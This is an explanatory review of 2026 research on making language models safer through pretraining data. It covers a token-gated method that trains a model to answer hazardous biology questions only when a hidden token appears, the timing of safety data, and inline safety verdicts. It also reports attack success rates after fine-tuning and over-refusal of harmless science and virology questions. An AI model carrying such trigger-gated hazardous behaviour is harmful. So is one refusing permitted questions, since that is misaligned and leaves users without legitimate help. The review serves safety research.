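To make a model refuse selectively, *Mark, Don't Erase* (Lee, Han and Yun, 2026) recommends marking hazardous text in the training data instead of removing it. The method, Token Inoculation, continues the pretraining of a finished chat model on biology papers, with a special token before each hazardous sentence. Fine-tuning then uses each hazardous question twice, teaching the model to give the true answer when the token is present and to refuse when it is absent. The provider never supplies the token when the model is deployed, so the model refuses hazardous questions. This extends inoculation prompting, which asks for the bad behaviour during training, to pretraining text.

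They compared the method with ordinary refusal training and RMU, an unlearning method, on a 14-billion-parameter model. A refusal counts as a wrong answer on both tests.

| Version | Hazardous biology, correct | General knowledge, correct |
|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 79.2% | 79.7% |
| Token Inoculation | 17.9% | 74.2% |
| Ordinary refusal training | 1.9% | 47.9% |
| RMU | 22.9% | 72.7% |

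Ordinary refusal training also made the model refuse many harmless science questions. Token Inoculation largely avoided this, though the model still refused 30% of harmless open-ended questions about virology. In a further experiment, models that had kept more hazardous knowledge were better at refusing only the hazardous questions (correlation 0.54 across 24 runs).

This is probably the clearest case for keeping harmful text, but only if outsiders can't access the weights. Lee, Han and Yun assume a hosted model whose users see only its output. Typing the token into a question didn't help an attacker, and refusals rose slightly. However, the method trains the model to give hazardous answers, so anyone who could fine-tune it might recover them quickly. For an open model, removing the harmful text is much safer.

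### When to start

Maini and colleagues applied their changes from the first token. Several of the same researchers later varied the timing in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026). They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens. The models trained on only safe pages until they were switched to the corpus with rewritten pages, refusals and, in some versions, warning tokens. The switch came after 0%, 20% or 60% of the tokens, and another model never switched.

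With ordinary decoding, switching after 20% or 60% of pretraining produced the safest base models and chat models. After tuning on GSM8K, switching at about 20% gave the lowest attack success rate. The base model that saw only safe pages throughout was the least safe, which supports the earlier finding that removing unsafe pages alone works poorly against compliance with harmful requests. With SafeBeam, switching at the very start worked best, probably because the model had the most time to learn what the warning token means.

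Making the changes early in pretraining did not reduce general ability. The model trained with them from the start averaged 37.2% on benchmarks, compared with 36.1% for the model trained without them.

Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may use safety lessons better once it has learned basic language and facts. The number of safety examples may also matter, since a later switch leaves room for fewer. Quantity alone can't explain why the middle start times often did best, but the experiment doesn't separate its effect from that of timing. The best start time also depended on the decoding method, and results conflict on when to add stories or comments about values, so any general rule is premature.

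### Teaching the model to check as it writes

A model trained on a perfectly clean corpus may still be able to work out harmful answers. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Beyond Safe Data*, using an invented world of drugs and health effects. Some texts go from drug to effect ("drug B leads to heart failure"), which a patient might need to know. Others go from effect to drug. The researchers counted a text as harmful only if it starts from a dangerous effect and names a drug that causes it.

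A small model trained on the data with all the harmful texts removed still fulfilled 43.2% of harmful requests after safety tuning and then harmless tuning. It had learned from safe examples how to work back from an effect to a drug, and from warnings which drugs were dangerous, and it could combine the two. Rewriting the harmful texts as warnings instead of removing them led to a higher rate, 62.0%. Removing every mention of a dangerous effect brought the rate close to zero, but accuracy on harmless questions dropped from 73.5% to 53.9%.

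Their own method, Safety Reflection Pretraining, trains the model to check its text as it writes. After each passage of up to about 100 words in the corpus, a classifier adds a short verdict, either "Safe" or "Unsafe" with a category. The training text ends after an unsafe verdict. The tuning data has the same verdicts, so the chat model assesses the request, writes a passage, assesses that, and stops if it finds harm. In the invented world, this cut the rate after harmless tuning to 2.2% and kept accuracy at 75.0%. Each verdict refers to the passage just before it, whereas Maini and colleagues' random warning tokens can appear before the harmful words.

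Li, Tang and colleagues also trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of real web text. After tuning on GSM8K maths problems, it fulfilled almost none of the harmful test requests. But the provider had mixed about 30 of the original tuning examples into the maths data and changed the chat template so that every answer began with a verdict. Without these measures, the attack success rate was 20.75% after harmless tuning and 79.5% after harmful tuning. With them, the rate after harmful tuning was 7.0%.

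If the software company tunes such a model through a hosted service, the provider can apply both measures. If the company downloads the model, it has to apply them itself, which would take little work as long as the developer publishes the tuning data and the template.

Verdicts may not need to be in the pretraining corpus to keep a model safe after harmless tuning, since a model that saw them only in post-training also stayed safe. Pretraining with verdicts made a difference mainly under harmful tuning and in spotting unsafe answers, with the share caught rising from 80% to 91% and slightly more false alarms. A developer worried only about tuning by well-meaning customers might get most of the benefit by adding verdicts to the tuning data, at a tiny fraction of the cost of labelling a corpus.

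Another option is to add good examples and leave the rest of the corpus unchanged. Tice and colleagues point out that adding their stories about well-behaved AI doesn't obviously require filtering the other text.

### What developers do now

Most leading labs filter their pretraining data in some way, according to Rathi and Radford. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that several had mentioned filtering for harmful content, but none had said precisely what they removed, how much, or how they checked that the filtering worked. The experiments with rewriting, warning tokens and verdicts used research models with at most a few billion parameters.

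Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a recent open model with 501 billion parameters, pretrained on 23.8 trillion curated tokens. That is about 40 times as much text as Sam and colleagues used. Reflection also gave Beam separate safety training, including reinforcement learning, and had outside firms test it before release.

Beam refuses or deflects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. Reflection says the first figure is the highest among comparable open models. Both figures describe the finished model, so they show the combined effect of the corpus and the safety training. Maini and colleagues' models differed little in safety at that stage, and the effect of their different corpora appeared only after tuning on maths problems. A company choosing between open models would learn more if developers also published both rates after a standard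 round of tuning on harmless data.
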